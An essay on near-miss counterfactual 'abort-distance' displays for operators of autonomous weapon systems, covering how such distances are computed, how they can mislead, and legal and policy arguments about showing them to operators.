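# Telling operators how close an autonomous system came to aborting: near-miss counterfactual displays and the evidence on human judgement

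## What an abort-distance display tells an operator

An abort-distance display on a weapon system's screen shows the operator how near a protected person or object would have to be to the target for the system to call off a strike. It is one of several kinds of explanation that describe a small difference in the facts that would have changed an automated decision. Some designers propose such displays in the hope that they will help operators judge the system's proposals better.

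Suppose a system proposes a strike on a parked vehicle. Its sensors have found one civilian, 75 metres from the vehicle, and a line on the screen reads, "System would abort if a civilian were within 60 metres." The operator can approve the strike, veto it, wait to see which way the civilian walks, or ask for more information, such as another pass of the camera or the age of the last image. Waiting also has risks, because a civilian walking straight towards the vehicle at an ordinary pace of about 1.4 metres a second would be within 60 metres in roughly eleven seconds.

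### Approving a strike and supervising one

Whether a strike goes ahead when the operator does nothing depends on the type of system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy in this area, defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The software may still find candidates, rank them and time the shot, but if the operator does nothing, there is no strike. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further input, so the strike goes ahead unless the operator intervenes, and the operator's job is to stop the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on a law and policy site, matches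 these two categories roughly to the academic terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

The hardware often doesn't determine the operator's role. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which a human decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission autonomously under supervision, but its operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security.

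An operator who approves each strike uses the line of text to decide whether to approve, while a supervisor uses the same line to decide whether to interrupt. A bad strike therefore needs a human act in the first case but only hesitation in the second. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recounts that when Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and their displays were confusing and at times wrong. That leaves little time to read a conditional sentence and think about it. Requiring approval doesn't guarantee thought either. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own deliberation, can turn the human into a passive approver.

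The U.S. Department of Defense requires that the interface give clear feedback on the system's status, and it suggests showing which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. A designer could do both with or without showing an abort distance. These rules date from January 2023 and may change. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

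### What the 60 and the 15 stand for

The line on the screen is a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines this as a statement that a system returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and all the rest had stayed constant. Here the variable is the civilian's distance. The system decided to strike with the civilian 75 metres away, and would have aborted if the distance had been under 60 metres.

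The 60 holds only if everything else stays the same, including the weapon, the target, the moment and the number of civilians (one). With three civilians or a larger warhead, it might be 90.

A near-miss counterfactual describes the smallest change that would reverse the system's decision, so it also measures how close the system came to deciding differently. Many other counterfactuals are true but give the operator almost no idea of that closeness, such as "If the civilian were leaning on the vehicle, the system would abort." The smallest change takes the system to its decision boundary, the set of situations at which it switches from one decision to the other. If only the civilian's position can vary, the boundary is a circle of radius 60 metres around the vehicle. The margin is the distance from the present situation to the boundary, in this case 15 metres.

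But a decision can have a large margin in one quantity and almost none in another. Suppose the system also aborts when its confidence that the vehicle is a rocket launcher falls below 80 per cent, and its confidence is now 81 per cent. The screen shows 15 metres to spare, but a drop in confidence of little more than one percentage point would stop the strike. Wachter and colleagues recognise that several counterfactuals can be true of one decision. They think a varied set will often be more informative than the single closest one, but someone still has to choose which ones to display.

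Puscas raises a similar difficulty about showing operators a figure such as an 87 per cent probability that a target is legitimate. They still have to work out whether 87 per cent is enough to engage and what the other 13 per cent means. Metres are easier to picture than probabilities, but operators still have to judge whether 15 metres is a lot.

### Three messages with one number

An operator could read the line on the screen in at least three ways, and the number 60 fits all of them.

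The display could state a rule in advance, such as that the system *will abort if* a civilian comes within 60 metres. This is a commitment about future behaviour, so an operator would naturally expect it to hold after approval too, for as long as the weapon can still turn away.

The display could show a live margin, such as *15 metres from aborting*. The figure changes as the civilian moves, and it is only as accurate as the system's detection of civilians. If the sensors have missed a second civilian asleep inside the vehicle, the true distance is zero, but the screen still shows 15 metres.

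The display could instead report after the strike that the system *would have aborted if* a civilian had been within 60 metres. Investigators can use that information, but it comes too late to alter the strike.

An operator's most dangerous mistake is probably to read a counterfactual as a rule the system will follow. A counterfactual computed when the system makes its proposal describes what the software would have decided at that moment on different inputs. It doesn't mean that the software will keep checking those inputs. An operator who takes it for a rule may approve at 75 metres, believing that the weapon will break off if the civilian walks closer, when nothing is tracking the distance any more. The U.S. Department of Defense does require something like such a rule. A system that cannot complete an engagement within its operational limits must terminate it or get further input from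 the operator. But engineers have to build that behaviour, and a counterfactual on the display is not evidence that they did.

Puscas makes a related distinction between explainability, which looks back at what a machine did, and display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of what it is doing. Puscas writes that transparency is arguably more valuable during a military operation, but that explanations can, when time permits, improve reviews and the operator's mental model of the system for next time. The abort distance has elements of both, because it takes the form of an after-the-fact explanation but its designers want to show it before the weapon fires.

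### What better judgement would look like

Operators' reports that they trust the system more and like the new display would be easy to collect, but they would not show whether the operators had become any better at their job. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with the system's proposal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people working with AI advice, separates the two because they can differ in practice. A person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, or may distrust it and have to rely on it anyway.

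Designers should aim for trust calibration, the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is in the case at hand. Suppose the system detects people well on open ground but poorly under trees. A well-calibrated operator trusts the displayed 75 metres when the vehicle is on a bare road and doubts it when the vehicle is beside an orchard.

Calibration can fail in both directions. Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong decisions, as when the sensors miss a child crouching 20 metres from the vehicle and the operator approves the strike. Under-reliance means rejecting its correct decisions, as when the operator vetoes a lawful strike on a correctly identified vehicle with nobody else nearby. Error detection is the ability to tell these situations apart, which is different from approving more or fewer strikes overall. Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate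 reliance that also requires people to act on the difference once they have seen it.

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes in 1988 shows how badly error detection can fail. In Puscas's account, an overly complex display made the controllers think the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was moving away. The crew then failed to challenge the Aegis combat system's identification of the plane as a fighter because they were overconfident in the system. A trust questionnaire that morning would presumably have recorded high trust without revealing this problem.

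Counting approvals doesn't work either, as some invented numbers show. A system makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound and 20 are wrong. An operator who approves everything makes the right call 80 times. Now add a display that makes the operator nervous, so that the operator vetoes half the proposals more or less at random. Approvals of wrong strikes fall from 20 to 10, which looks like progress, but the operator also throws out 40 sound proposals and is now right only 50 times. A better display might help the operator catch 16 of the 20 wrong proposals at the cost of 4 sound ones, which makes 92 right calls. Only the better display has improved error detection. (The two kinds of mistake don't weigh the same when one of them kills bystanders, and a commander might reasonably prefer the nervous operator to the one who approves everything. But then an order to veto more often would do the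 job, with no display at all.)

Raees and Papangelis report that features or procedures added to improve appropriate reliance on AI advice did so in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and the tasks came mostly from education, business and leisure. These results are weak evidence of what a trained crew would do with a live weapon, but they are reason enough not to assume that an extra line of explanation helps.

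### Where the idea comes from

The term "near miss" entered machine learning in 1970, with Patrick Winston's work on teaching a computer concepts such as "arch" from examples. In safety work the term means an accident that almost happened, but Winston used it for an example that almost belongs to a category. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) retells the arch example. An arch has two pillars with a space between them and a roof on top. A tower of blocks is a far miss, which teaches little because it differs from an arch in too many ways. Two pillars pushed together under a roof are a near miss. Only the gap is missing, so the contrast shows that the gap is essential. Carefully chosen near misses can speed up learning considerably.

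Rabold and colleagues reversed the method by having the machine present near misses to a person to explain a concept it has learned. They also distinguish near misses from counterfactuals. Their near misses can involve only people and objects already in the data. For the strike, a near miss in their sense would be an earlier mission from the log in which a civilian stood at 58 metres and the system aborted. The counterfactual is today's strike with the civilian imagined closer. An investigator could check the logged mission against other records, but not the imagined strike, which exists only as software output.

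Wachter and colleagues brought counterfactuals into the debate over European data protection law. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people affected by a decision to understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time, without exposing how the algorithm works. A loan applicant can respond to such an explanation by trying to earn more, but a weapon operator has no use for advice on how to make the system abort and needs to know whether the strike it proposes is a mistake.

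Wachter and colleagues say plainly that counterfactuals describe what a system believes, which need not match reality. Their example is a person who considers someone trustworthy because that someone is a Capricorn. The belief does depend on the star sign, but a star sign is no evidence of trustworthiness. They start from a condition that philosophers of knowledge call sensitivity, which holds when a person would not believe a claim if it were false. In their version, the person would not believe the claim if some *other* fact were false. That substitution is most of the problem for an operator, who wants to know whether the system would still propose this strike if the strike were wrong. The abort distance shows only whether the system would still propose it if one reading were lower.

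An abort-distance display might still help, and experiments could test this, but no published study seems to have shown weapon operators an abort distance and measured their judgement. Puscas wrote in 2022 that much more research was needed on what transparency information autonomous weapons should display, and drew several lessons from the car industry in the meantime. The closest evidence comes from studies of driving, decision aids and the psychology of risk, in which a wrong answer seldom has serious consequences for the participants and nobody is trying to fool the sensors.

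## How the abort distance is computed and put into words

How an abort distance is found depends on how the system decides to abort. If engineers wrote the abort rule by hand, the distance may be a number in the code, and the display only has to copy it. If the system learned from examples when to abort, no one specified a distance, and a second program has to search for one. In both cases, the operator could see the same line, "System would abort if a civilian were within 60 metres".

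### Reading the number off a written rule

The ethical governor, an early and detailed design with handwritten rules, sits between the software that proposes to fire and the hardware that fires, and it blocks any proposal that breaks a rule. Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a prototype running with a simulated armed drone by 2009.

Each rule is a short record with a label (prohibition or obligation), a source (the laws of war or the orders for this mission), a description in plain English and a condition a computer can check. In one example, the condition holds when the system has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The governor turns sensor readings into true-or-false statements and tests every active rule against them. Any prohibition that applies blocks the strike. If none applies, the governor still looks for a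 rule that requires the attack, because Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot's lethal act should be obligatory under its orders, not merely permissible.

The laboratory tried this on a scenario from a 2006 news story, in which a simulated drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies, and the governor suppresses the attack. The drone then resumes its mission. The design also calls for notifying the operator, who can read a plain-English description of the rule that stopped the strike.

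An abort distance for cemeteries would be easy to get from this rule, because the code has to define "near" as a number of metres. If that number is 200, the abort distance is 200 metres.

Risk to civilians is harder to handle, even in this system. Once a proposal has passed the rules, a collateral damage estimator searches for the available weapon and release position that would destroy the target with the least harm. It gives each weapon a radius within which bystanders would be hit. The prototype uses hypothetical radii of 20 feet for a Hellfire missile and 2,000 feet for a 500-pound bomb. The estimator then weighs the expected damage against the target's importance on a five-step scale, accepting no collateral damage for the least important targets and a high level for the most important. In another of the laboratory's scenarios, the governor approves a bomb on a convoy close to a hospital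 and an apartment building. It finds a release position that spares both buildings but might kill the people in a parked taxi.

The governor aborts only when no option passes its checks, so its code contains no fixed civilian distance that triggers an abort. If a civilian walks closer to the target, the governor might switch to a smaller weapon, release it from another position or proceed despite the likely death. To find an abort distance, a designer would have to move an imaginary civilian towards the target in small steps, rerun the estimator each time and record where the governor first aborts. The result would also depend heavily on which weapons the drone was carrying.

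The governor's written reasons don't include a margin either. An operator could learn from them that a rule about cultural property blocked one strike but not another, but not that in the second case the cemetery was 210 metres away and the limit was 200.

The same laboratory designed an interface, the responsibility advisor, to go with the governor. Most of it concerns the period before a mission. The operator logs in, gives the date of their last training and picks a mission. They then read the mission's obligations one at a time and tick a box for each. Next, they see any prohibitions that have changed since that training. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility.

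The advisor also handles overrides during the mission. The governor sets a variable called "permission to fire" to true or false, and an override flips it. An operator can stop a permitted strike at once, as with an emergency stop. Forcing a forbidden strike takes two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The screen lists and explains every prohibition they would violate, and the operator has to tick each one off. The system then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

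An abort-distance line would matter most to an operator deciding whether to stop a permitted strike. But this is the only override for which the design requires no explanation beforehand, with good reason, since reading takes time.

Nobody has shown that any of this improves an operator's judgement. The laboratory had implemented only part of the advisor, and in its feasibility experiment one of the experimenters played a naïve user and checked that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared. Arkin and colleagues left to further experiments the question of whether advised users follow the laws of war more closely than unadvised ones. The prototype does show that a system with handwritten rules can give a readable reason for holding fire.

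### Searching for the number in a learned model

Some learned models consist of readable rules. Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, derives such rules from examples, and Rabold and colleagues use these rules to generate near misses. One of their learned rules is that A is the grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of some person C, and C is a parent of B. To explain why Ian is Kate's grandfather, their program, GENME, swaps a condition for its opposite, such as "male" for "female". It then searches the family records for people who fit the altered rule but not the original, and finds Jodie, Kate's grandmother.

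GENME ranks near misses by how many people in the original explanation it had to replace. Jodie replaces Ian and everyone else stays the same, so this is the nearest possible miss. Of the 96 pairs of people in the records who are not grandfather and grandchild, GENME classed eight as near misses, and Jodie and Kate were the only pair that needed just one replacement.

For the strike, the learned rule might be to attack if the vehicle is a launcher and every civilian is beyond 60 metres. GENME would swap "beyond" for "within" and search the mission log for the closest recorded abort. If that abort had a civilian at 41 metres, the operator would see 41 and not the actual limit of 60. Someone also has to list the opposites in advance, because plain negation is often too vague. Rabold and colleagues point out that "not large" could mean small or medium. Similarly, "not a civilian" could mean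 a soldier, an animal or an empty road.

Neural networks have no such rules to edit, only weights. The search that Wachter and colleagues propose needs only a model that turns inputs into a score. It looks for the altered inputs x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + dist(x, x′)

Here x is the actual inputs, such as the civilian's distance and the system's confidence that the person is a civilian, and f is the trained model, which turns inputs into a score. The target y′ is the score at which the decision changes. The squared term measures how far the score for the altered inputs, x′, is from that target, and dist measures how far x′ is from x. Minimizing dist alone would leave the inputs unchanged, so the multiplier λ gives weight to the squared term. Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, then raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target.

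The computer keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the example, which is the reverse of training. This search can get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

An invented model with two inputs shows what comes out. Suppose the system aborts when

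0.02(100 − d) + 0.5c ≥ 1.2

where d is the civilian's distance from the vehicle in metres and c is the system's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the person is a civilian. In the opening scene d is 75, and let c be 0.8. The score is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is 0.3 short of an abort. If c stays at 0.8, the score reaches 1.2 when d falls to 60, and that gives the 60 metres on the operator's screen.

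The abort distance in metres is 40 + 25c, where c is the system's confidence, so it changes by 2.5 metres for every 0.1 change in confidence. It is 55 metres at c = 0.6 and 62.5 at c = 0.9. Suppose the civilian walks towards the vehicle and passes under some trees, where the camera's view is worse and confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The abort distance then falls from 60 metres to 55. An operator still relying on the 60-metre figure expects an abort at 58 metres, but none comes.

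Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats inputs as independent of one another, although they often aren't. They defend this partly by arguing that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to a lay audience, but they concede that experts deciding on an intervention might eventually benefit from one. A weapon operator seems more like these experts than like a lay person such as a loan applicant.

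If confidence may vary as well as distance, the answer depends on how the designer measures "smallest change". Suppose the designer adds up the squared change in each input, with one metre counting the same as one whole unit of confidence. The smallest change that causes an abort is then to move the civilian about two centimetres and raise the confidence to 1.4, or 140 per cent, which is meaningless. Capping confidence at 1 gives a possible but odd answer: "System would abort if the civilian were at 65 metres and it were certain that the person was a civilian."

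Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then computed what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. When they used plain squared differences, one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 needed 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. They fixed this by dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median, a measure of typical spread) and adding up the results without squaring them. The same student then needed only a better exam score, 34.9 instead of 18.3.

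This second measure tends to change only a few inputs, so the sentences it produces are short. In the strike example, if distances in the mission log typically spread by 20 metres and confidence by 0.1, it changes distance alone and gives 60 metres again. But if distances in the log spread by only 5 metres and confidence by 0.3, changes in confidence count for less, and the answer goes back to 65 metres with full certainty. The answer changes because the mission log is different, even though the weapon and the civilian are the same. A designer can avoid this by letting only distance vary, as the opening display does.

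An operator who is told only a distance in metres can't conclude that the system's confidence didn't affect the decision. Wachter and colleagues give a similar warning about race: if a counterfactual changes a person's race, then race affected the decision, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

### When the decision unfolds over time

So far the system has made one decision from one set of readings. A drone that approaches, circles, identifies a target and releases a weapon makes many decisions, and each affects the next. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation doesn't carry over directly to agents that learn to act in sequence, because such agents also have goals and plans. The strike might have been stopped by a change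 in a civilian's position half a minute earlier or by a different mission goal, and a search through the present readings would miss both.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, handle timing by comparing whole traces, which are moment-by-moment records of a system's inputs and outputs. A contrastive explanation is another trace that the same system could have produced and in which the outcome doesn't occur. It is minimal if no other such trace can be reached by making only some of the same changes to the original.

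The running example is an arbiter that gives two users access to a shared resource and favours user 1. In the actual trace, both users request access at every step and user 1 always gets it. The closest trace in which user 1 never gets access is the one in which user 1 never requests it, because if only one request were deleted, the arbiter would grant the next one.

The same reasoning applies to a weapon that checks for civilians repeatedly. Suppose it checks once a second for the last five seconds before release and aborts only if a civilian is within 60 metres at two checks in a row, so that a single false detection can't cancel the strike. There are then four minimal contrastive traces, with a civilian inside the circle at checks 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5. A civilian who runs in just before the fifth check would not trigger an abort, because they would be present at only one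 check. The line "System would abort if a civilian were within 60 metres" is therefore false for this weapon. An accurate line would be "System would abort if a civilian were within 60 metres for two checks in a row before release."

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's method works with inputs that are either true or false, so someone has to supply a condition such as "within 60 metres" in advance, and the search can't find the 60-metre threshold itself. The method also needs a complete model of the system as a finite set of states, which a neural network doesn't readily provide. Even checking whether a given trace is a minimal explanation is PSPACE-complete, meaning that every known general method can take exponentially long. Their prototype handles small examples that they coded by hand.

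Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, explain a system's behaviour by rerunning it in a simulator, without needing a model of its internals. In their example, a self-driving car crashes on a track full of obstacles. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that produces the same crash when all the others are removed. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal prevents that crash. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6, so removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent it, while removing 1 and 3 together does.

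An operator could mix these up. Suppose the system classifies the parked vehicle as a rocket launcher if the outline fits and either the heat reading or a radio signal fits too. "The outline and the heat reading were enough" is then a correct sufficient explanation. An operator who knows that the heat reading is unreliable might think there is no longer enough evidence for the strike, but the system would still propose it because the radio signal is present. The necessary explanations are the outline alone, or the heat reading and the radio signal together.

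To find a necessary explanation, Yaacov and colleagues' program removes random groups of obstacles, reruns the simulation and records which removals change the outcome. An obstacle gets a high score if it belongs to a small group whose removal changes the outcome. The program then removes obstacles in order of score until the crash no longer happens, and puts back any that turn out not to matter. With 15 to 19 obstacles, this took between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs, depending on the track. In every setting, it took fewer runs than an exhaustive search.

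Knowing which obstacles matter also helps the program compute distances, because it shifts only those obstacles and looks for the smallest shift that avoids the crash. In two driving simulators, this nearly always produced closer counterfactuals than either of two rival methods. For a civilian near a target, the corresponding output would be an abort distance that takes the whole approach into account. But with a budget of 400 simulation runs, the search took at least about seven minutes, while the Patriot operators of 2003 had ten seconds. At that speed the method suits investigators and engineers, but a live display would need a precomputed or much cruder answer. The method is also limited by the simulation, since a simulated track contains only what the programmers put there.

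### Putting the answer on the screen

The search produces a list of changed inputs, and a template turns the list into a sentence. Wachter and colleagues include only the changed inputs in their program's sentences. This keeps the sentences short but leaves out the condition that everything else stays constant. A complete sentence for the opening scene would be: "With this weapon, and at 80 per cent confidence that the person is a civilian, the system would abort if that person were within 60 metres of the vehicle." This takes several times as long to read as "Abort distance: 60 m".

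A point counterfactual gives one value, as in "System would abort if the civilian were 60 metres from the vehicle." Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* that most search methods produce point counterfactuals, and they compare these with intervals in a house-price experiment. Taken literally, the 60-metre sentence gives no information about whether the system would abort at 59 metres or 40. It is also fragile, because the system would go ahead at 60.1 metres.

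An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as "System would abort if the civilian were anywhere from 0 to 60 metres from the vehicle." The opening line, with its "within 60 metres", is also an interval counterfactual. In the invented formula, the score only rises as the civilian gets closer, so a system that aborts at 60 metres would also abort at every shorter distance. This may not hold for a neural network, which might abort at 60 metres and at 50 but not at 30, perhaps because its training data contained few people that close to a vehicle. A search that stopped at 60 metres would miss the failure to abort at 30.

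Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, close this gap by searching for a region in which every point changes the decision. Their method alternates between two computations. The first proposes the nearest candidate, and the second searches a box of a chosen size around it for the point that falls furthest short of changing the decision. If the second finds such a point, it is added as a condition on the next proposal. The process stops when every point in the box changes the decision, within a small tolerance. The sides of the box give the ranges to display. In their loan example, an income of $50,000 becomes a range of $50,000 to $54,200.

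Presumably the bank would also lend to someone on $60,000. The box covers only the region where the method can confirm that the decision changes, and the decision may change outside it too. If the box reached five metres either way, the strike display would read "between 50 and 60 metres", and an operator might reasonably wonder about a civilian at 40. The designer of a weapon would want the range to extend down to zero, and would have to check all of it.

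The box can cover confidence as well. If the statement has to hold at any confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, the invented formula gives "within 55 metres", the lowest abort distance in that range. The statement shown to the operator would then have stayed true when the civilian walked under the trees. However, Maragno and colleagues show that a region which is safe against small changes in the inputs can still fail after small changes in the model, so the distances need to be recomputed after a software update.

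A semifactual describes a change that would leave the decision as it is: "Even if the civilian were 14 metres closer, the system would still propose the strike." A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision, while a semifactual search usually looks for the largest change that doesn't. Aryal and Keane, in *Even If Explanations*, survey several ways to find one. One method finds the nearest recorded case with the opposite decision, then picks the case most like it that still has the original decision. Another fits a simple model to the cases around the present one and picks the neighbour closest to the decision boundary. Their own method looks for the recorded case that differs most in one feature while the decision and, ideally, the other features stay the same. In the mission log, this could be a strike that went ahead with a civilian at 62 metres.

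Semifactuals can also be about confidence. Under the invented formula, even full certainty that the person is a civilian raises the score only to 1.0 at 75 metres, so the display could read, "Even if the system were certain that this person is a civilian, it would still propose the strike." This is arguably more useful to an operator than the abort distance, because it shows that a clearer picture of the person wouldn't stop the system.

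It invites the question why. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, try to answer it automatically. Their program makes the largest plausible change to one feature and then retraces the path to it in small steps, measuring how much each feature contributes to the decision along the way. As the changed feature loses influence, another usually gains it, and the program names the one that gains most. They found this seesaw in 89 per cent of about 10,000 good semifactuals from everyday data sets such as credit records. The strike display could then add, "because the person is 75 metres away". (The invented formula is too simple for their method to work on, since distance and confidence contribute separately and neither gains when the other changes.)

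Aryal and Keane also set conditions under which a semifactual isn't misleading. The statement should hold under small disturbances, and the unchanged decision shouldn't depend on hidden interactions with other inputs. The statement that the system would not have aborted even with the civilian 14 metres closer, at 61 metres, does poorly on both conditions. If confidence rose from 0.8 to 0.9 as the person came nearer, the abort distance would be 62.5 metres and the system would abort.

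Instead of a sentence, the display could draw a circle with a radius of 60 metres around the vehicle on the map and put a dot at the civilian's position, 15 metres outside it. The operator would see at once which way the civilian is walking and whether a second person is near the line, and both are hard to fit into one sentence. If the system recomputes the abort distance continuously, the circle grows and shrinks with the confidence reading, which might puzzle an operator who takes it for a fixed safety zone. A designer could instead shade the band between 55 and 62.5 metres, where the decision depends on the confidence reading. If there are several people with different confidence readings, each needs a separate circle.

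## Three views on showing it to operators

A designer who can compute an abort distance still has to decide who should see it. Lawyers, campaigners, philosophers and interface researchers have argued for years about whether the people who use autonomous weapons need explanations of what the software does. Nobody seems to have published an argument specifically about abort distances, but much of that debate applies to them.

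Some authors want operators to see what would change the system's decision. Others think that explanations are for engineers, and that testing, training and limits on use protect people in the field. Some also worry that a precise number does harm by making the system's picture of the scene seem more reliable than it is. Several authors give good arguments for more than one view.

### Operators should see what would change the decision

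People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. An operator who asks why the system proposes to strike the parked vehicle probably wants to know why it would strike now, with a civilian 75 metres away, instead of holding fire. The one-line message "System would abort if a civilian were within 60 metres" answers at least part of that question, while a full list of sensor readings and model weights wouldn't answer it.

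A supervisor also has to foresee what the system will do next. Puscas sets out the standard model of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means and projects what will happen. The operator can perceive a civilian at 75 metres without any help from an abort distance. But the operator needs the abort distance to understand that 75 metres is too far to stop the strike, and to expect an abort in about eleven seconds if the civilian keeps walking towards the vehicle. (The software also has to be still checking.)

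Interface researchers have recommended something similar for automated systems in general. Puscas cites advice that screens should include cues about the automation's current mode and its boundary conditions, the limits of what it can handle. A boundary condition might be fog too thick for the camera, whereas a system that changes its decision at an abort distance of 60 metres is working as designed. Showing either one serves much the same purpose, which is to let someone who may have to step in see the change coming. A moving margin would also give the supervisor something to do. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours, and Puscas reports a British defence ministry centre's suggestion that operators would stay more alert if they had things to explore, such as boundaries and anomalies.

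The legal argument is based on responsibility. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) point out that the law of war judges an attack largely by what the attacker could expect beforehand. The treaty rules use words such as "expected" and "anticipated". They don't penalise bad luck or reasonable mistakes, but the attacker has to take account of everything there is to know, including how the weapon behaves in that place against that enemy. A commander who can't tell how the software will react to a crowd or a decoy can't form the expectations the law requires. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque weapon could violate the law, even though no treaty bans opaque software as such.

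Opacity causes more trouble after a bad strike, when a court has to establish intent. Kwik and Van Engers discuss an American case about a trader whose program placed fake orders to manipulate the market. The court found that he had intended this, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked the programmers for that function. If he had asked only for profit and the program had learned to place fake orders by itself, a conviction would have been doubtful. A commander who used an opaque weapon could be similarly hard to convict.

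Courts also have to establish causation. If a gust of wind diverts a missile from a military radio station to the apartment building next door, the person who launched it still counts as the cause, because wind is foreseeable. It is much harder to call that person the cause if the missile went astray because of a software error that nobody can trace.

An operator who has seen the abort distance can less easily claim ignorance. In an article on later work by the same two lawyers, the Asser Institute (2024), an international law centre in The Hague, summarises the principle that users can be held to account if they evidently understood how the AI would behave. But Puscas warns that if a system is fully transparent, the operator could take the entire blame for an error, since software can't be blamed.

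Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to review new weapons, wants users to understand a weapon before they use it. In *Article 36 Podcast episode 5*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that a user should be able to explain which external conditions will trigger the weapon, though they don't expect anyone to read the code. They describe a system that has learned from examples to recognise tanks. If nobody knows which features it has learned, the user can say only that it will attack things that somehow look like tanks. They borrow the test from European data protection law, under which a person subject to an automated decision can demand a meaningful explanation of it.

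Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes making explicability, meaning that people can understand a technology's inner workings, a legal requirement. This would prohibit some kinds of system outright, give weapon reviewers something to check in the rest, and make it easier to hold someone accountable. Minor and colleagues add that accountability has to follow real understanding, because a bureaucracy can always name somebody to take the blame.

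All of this supports something weaker than a live display. Minor and colleagues want users to know the conditions that make a weapon fire, but an abort distance is a condition that makes it hold fire. An operator could know the 60-metre abort distance and still not know that the system classifies any long vehicle with pipes on its roof as a launcher.

Kwik and Van Engers say that pushing for interpretation at the moment of deployment would probably not be reasonable or efficient, since lives are at stake and few commanders could follow the algorithm. The commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in that situation, and they cite a suggestion that knowing how inputs relate to outputs would probably be enough. An abort distance is this kind of knowledge, but a briefing the evening before could also provide it, at least for typical cases.

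The best legal reason for giving operators information during the mission comes from Sari (2026), a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets. The duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object that the weapon is about to attack, so nobody can fully meet it when switching the weapon on. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, points out that users of such weapons can't determine in advance who or what they will hit, or exactly when and where. Some verification therefore has to happen after activation. But Sari divides that work between people and machines, so an operator doesn't necessarily have to do it by reading a screen.

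American policy comes closest to regulating the operator's display. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which Puscas quotes, required an interface that trained operators could readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023 with a version that also requires clear status feedback. An update ordered in June 2026 was still pending in July, according to Just Security, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. "Status" could include how close the system is to aborting, or it could mean only that the weapon is armed and tracking.

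### Explanations are mainly for engineers

Many autonomous weapons work so simply that their decisions need no explanation. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, lists several that armed forces have used for decades, mostly without any AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the radio signature of a radar station. A ship's close-in gun classifies something as a threat mainly by its speed and heading. Its crew needs to know that it will shoot at anything fast that comes straight at the ship, and they can learn that in training.

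The same goes for an abort rule that engineers wrote by hand. If the code suppresses any strike within 200 metres of a cemetery, the operator can learn that distance in a classroom. Wood's standard for using these weapons responsibly is predictability, which means people have to know when the weapon will work and when it won't, and act on that. Knowing why may help them learn faster, but they don't need to be able to repair the weapon.

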